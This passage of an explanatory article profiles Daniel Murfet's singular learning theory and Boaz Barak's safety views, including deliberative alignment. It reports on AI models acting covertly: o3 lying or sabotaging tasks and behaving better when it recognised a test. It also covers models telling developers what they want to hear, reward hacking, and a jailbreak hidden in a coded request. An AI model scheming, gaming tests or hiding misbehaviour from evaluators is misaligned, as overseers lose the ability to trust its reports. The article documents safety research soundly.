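The early interview supports this account. In it, Murfet said that it wasn't yet obvious to him that deep mathematics could help, and that alignment might not be possible at all. By mid-2023 he had proposed studying how structure develops in a network during training, much as biologists study embryos. In May 2024 he told Filan that applications to alignment motivated most of his research. He is also a founder of Timaeus, a safety non-profit built on the theory, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*.

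### How the theory weighs simplicity against accuracy

Ordinary statistics assumes that changing a model's parameters changes its predictions, but neural networks violate this assumption. In many of them, for example, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves every prediction the same. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed singular learning theory to cover such models.

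The theory uses a number called the learning coefficient, *λ*, to measure how freely the parameters can move. In the simplest case, *λ* is half the number of directions in which a small change makes the loss worse. For a network with ten parameters, *λ* is 5 if all ten must stay where they are and 4 if two can move freely. Mathematicians call the second solution more degenerate.

More degenerate solutions are surrounded by a larger volume of parameter settings with nearly the same loss. The volume of settings whose loss is within *ε* of the solution's shrinks roughly as *ε* to the power *λ*, which is smaller for more degenerate solutions. If *ε* becomes a hundred times smaller, the volume shrinks by a factor of 100 million when *λ* is 4 and 10 billion when *λ* is 5. A Bayesian learner gives weight to all these settings, so it tends to favour the more degenerate of two equally accurate solutions.

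When their accuracy differs, the learner compares their free energies. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), by Watanabe, contains the approximation

*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average loss on them and log is the natural logarithm. The solution with the lower *F* gets more of the probability. The first term grows in proportion to *n* and the second far more slowly, so accuracy wins in the end.

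*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Chen, Lau, Murfet and colleagues (2023), studied a case in which the loss and *λ* are both known exactly. A tiny network receives six numbers, compresses them to two, and tries to reconstruct all six. It represents each input as an arrow on a flat surface. One solution arranges five arrows in a pentagon and ignores the sixth input. Another arranges all six in a hexagon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a *λ* of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819, but a higher *λ*, 8.5, because the sixth arrow fixes three more parameters.

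| Training examples | *F* for the pentagon | *F* for the hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.87 + 32.24 = 39.11 | 4.82 + 39.14 = 43.96 |
| 1,000 | 68.74 + 48.35 = 117.09 | 48.19 + 58.72 = 106.91 |

With 100 examples, the odds favour the pentagon by about 130 to 1 (a difference of 4.85 in *F*), although it is less accurate. With 1,000 examples, they favour the hexagon by about 27,000 to 1. The odds are even at around 445 examples, though the formula leaves out smaller terms that would move this point.

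A Bayesian learner thus jumps from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues confirmed the main predicted jump. They also trained the network in the ordinary way, by gradient descent, and found that it moved through the same polygons. Each sudden drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated *λ*.

### What this could do for alignment

Murfet's argument starts from a claim by Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Developers mostly align models by changing the data the models learn from, as in RLHF. Some patterns in that data are deeper than others. Arithmetic, for example, explains many different things in the world, and planning may too. A rule about how to treat users may explain only the examples that developers added. If a network learns deep patterns more firmly, it could still plan in an unfamiliar situation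 but no longer follow the rule.

Murfet wants to measure which structures in a model are deep and which are fragile by watching them form during training. He called this the optimistic story and said it didn't have much support yet. A developer who could make such measurements might learn before releasing a model that one of its safety rules was shallow, but would still have to find a way to make the rule deeper.

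The theory also bears on arguments about which solutions training tends to find. *Patterning* (2026) describes *λ* as determining which of two equally accurate algorithms a Bayesian learner prefers. This matters for safety because two algorithms can agree on all the training data and behave differently elsewhere. Some alignment researchers had assumed that training favours the solution with the shortest description. Murfet replied that short instructions are no use if a single error ruins them. A degenerate solution can be long but redundant, as in a network where one component takes over when another fails. This weakens arguments that rely on shortness alone to predict deceptive AI, but it doesn't show that training avoids deception.

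He admits that a good theory of deep learning could also make AI more capable. He thinks the danger is small if companies can reach advanced AI without theory, as they have so far. If progress stalled and theory looked likely to restart it, he would reconsider.

### Tests on language models

Murfet and his colleagues estimated *λ* throughout the training of language models with about three million parameters. They found that the models learned different things in four or five stages, though the loss mostly fell smoothly. Preliminary results for GPT-2 Small, which is about fifty times larger, looked similar. Murfet suggested that larger models learn so many things at once that steady progress on one hides a jump in another.

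The estimates are uncertain. They were fairly accurate for simplified networks of up to 100 million parameters, where the true *λ* is known, but for language models, Murfet said, "we have basically no idea". He trusted the changes in *λ* more than its values.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked such measurements against a mechanism they had identified separately. They gave Pythia-1B, an open model, sequences of nested brackets such as ( [ ] ) and asked which closing bracket came next. They altered parts of the network to work out which ones did the task. They then measured the shape of the loss around all 144 components at 154 points in training.

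When a component came to matter more for the answer, the loss around it usually became more steeply curved, with a median correlation of 0.51. This result is encouraging but limited, because much of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model, and the measure was ordinary curvature, which Grosse's K-FAC approximates, rather than *λ*. A measure closer to *λ* tracked changes across the components in general, but not the growth of a component that was already part of the bracket mechanism. Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating *λ*, which tries out nearby parameter values. With its standard settings, it moved weights by several times their own size, so the altered model no longer made the same predictions.

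The main doubt is whether a theory of Bayesian learning applies to gradient descent, which follows a single path downhill and may never come near the solution with the lowest free energy. Levine calls this a central open question, and Murfet agrees that nobody has proved the connection. The polygons show that the two kinds of learning can match in a very small network. The formula is also exact only as *n* goes to infinity, even for Bayesian learners. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in networks with very many parameters, the error could be enormous for any realistic amount of data.

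### Barak's early scepticism

Barak worked on computational complexity and cryptography and wrote a graduate textbook on complexity with Sanjeev Arora. He later took up the foundations of machine learning. In November 2022 he and Ben Edelman, a Harvard doctoral student, published an essay arguing that AI would change the world but wouldn't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess".

They distinguished short tasks from long-term strategy. They expected AI to surpass people at short tasks, such as writing a program or proving a theorem, where a system can get quick feedback. Over years, they argued, the world is so unpredictable that extra intelligence brings less and less advantage. A machine with long-term plans would also face people who had powerful AI tools. The argument is weaker if those tools share the machine's aims, or if companies train agents on longer and longer tasks until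 the distinction no longer holds.

Barak wrote *Thoughts on AI safety* in April 2023, after giving a three-hour lecture on the subject in his deep learning course. He began with a broad definition of AI safety that included fatal accidents involving self-driving cars.

Barak had joined OpenAI by the end of 2024. He announced on his homepage that he would be at both Harvard and OpenAI from autumn 2025, and wrote in a later biography that he works on alignment and safety at OpenAI. He gave no reason for the move in either place. In his January 2025 essay on safety, he explained why he thinks the problem needs work, but not why he went to OpenAI to do it or whether he had changed his mind since 2022.

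### "Six Thoughts on AI Safety"

In that essay, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak expected AI to reach "AGI level" in technical ability within two to four years, though he thought its economic effects would take much longer. He presented six claims in their strongest form:

1. AI safety will not solve itself.
2. An AI scientist will not solve it either.
3. Alignment means robust, reasonable compliance, not love of humanity.
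4. Detection matters more than prevention.
5. Alignment doesn't require interpretability and can't rest on it alone.
6. People could live through the arrival of a superintelligence that isn't aligned.

For the first, he compared AI with aviation. Everybody wanted safe flights, yet it took fifty years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold, and there won't be that much time to make AI safe. He also called safety and alignment "AI capabilities", which removes the distinction Zhong tried to draw. If he is right, a researcher at OpenAI needn't worry so much about which category their work falls into, but they would still have to ask whether it makes dangerous abilities arrive sooner.

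His second claim conflicts with Bowman's plan to have AI do much of the remaining safety research. Barak doubts there will be a gap between the first AI that can do expert research and the wide use of powerful agents. He also thinks good ideas need time and preparation to take effect. For example, in 1996 researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, but many systems still used it in 2020.

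Barak would rather have an AI system follow detailed rules than reason from a principle such as human welfare. When the rules don't cover a case, he wants it to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and didn't follow procedure. Barak acknowledges that his approach would prevent an AI from doing the same, and he accepts this because he wants people to decide when to break the rules. His approach therefore depends heavily on who writes the rules, which he leaves open.

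Barak argues for detection because someone who is refused help with a weapon will look elsewhere, while an alarm lets others stop them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* agreed with the conclusion but thought Barak had chosen the wrong example. The commenter considered misuse by customers a tiny part of the risk and thought detection mattered more for catching an AI system scheming, which would be useful evidence.

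Barak disagrees with Murfet most clearly in his fifth claim. He suspects that the algorithms inside a network are messy, so no account simple enough to understand will be right 99.999% of the time. For safety he would choose reliability over understanding, as people do with companies and large programs. Interpretability could still help compare training methods. Murfet might answer that reliability on familiar tests is little evidence of which rules will hold in unfamiliar situations. Barak has no theory for that either, and says nobody yet knows how to achieve the robust compliance he wants.

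The last claim continues his 2022 argument. With its present weapons, North Korea could have conquered much of the world two hundred years ago, but today its neighbours and rivals are stronger. Similarly, a hostile superintelligence would be less dangerous if most other superintelligences were defending people. The argument assumes that AI systems fail independently. If leading companies train their systems by similar methods, the same hidden flaw could affect most of those systems at once, including those meant to defend people.

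### Deliberative alignment

Barak co-authored the December 2024 paper in which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment. Earlier safety training gave a model examples of good and bad answers, from which it had to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering.

The team begins with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but has had no safety training. It gives the model a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy, and the model reasons about how the policy applies and then answers. Another model, also given the policy, grades the results, and the team keeps the good ones. The team then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so the model has to memorize the rules.

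The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers new requests and the grader scores each answer against the policy. The grader has no access to the reasoning at this stage, because rewarding it directly could teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good. Nobody has to write example answers by hand.

In one of the team's examples, a user disguises a request in a simple code, asking for payment methods an adult website can use without the police tracing them. The model decodes the request, works out which rule applies and refuses. OpenAI used the method on its o1 models, which resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. These aims often conflict, as Irpan's consistency training showed. Training on safety examples written only in plain English also carried over to coded requests and other languages.

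In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, put the method to a harder test by using it to teach models not to act covertly, for example by lying or secretly sabotaging a task. Barak was again a co-author. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced covert behaviour, so the true improvement may be smaller. Bowman described a similar problem in 2022, in which a model knows enough about its developers to tell them what they want to hear.

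Deliberative alignment puts Barak's third claim into practice by training a model to apply written rules with some judgement. He has said its most exciting feature is that it gets better as models improve. A more capable model should understand a policy better. Whether it also learns to follow the policy depends on the grader detecting violations, which becomes harder as the model's work becomes harder to judge.

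### Writing and teaching since 2025

Barak has continued to write about safety under his own name. His LessWrong posts include a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on extinction from AI, and *You will be OK*, from New Year's Day 2026. A post two weeks later covered "confessions", another detection method, in which a model answers and then writes a separate report on whether it broke any rules. Training rewards the report only for honesty. His blog also has a more pessimistic essay based on a lecture, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, though he allows that the year could be 2035 or 2040.

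Barak taught a course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025 and is teaching one again in autumn 2026. According to lecture notes on his blog, students have covered how companies train models, the economics of AI and whether AI could speed up its own development. Carlini gave the lecture on hacking. Schulman is scheduled to speak in October on grading, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task) and alignment, which suggests that he kept his interest in the subject after leaving Anthropic.

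Barak begins *Math after AI*, published in August 2026, by recalling that for years he had liked nothing better than working on a mathematical problem with only an empty page in front of him. Ten years earlier, after watching a game of Go, Murfet had started to wonder what would become of that activity.
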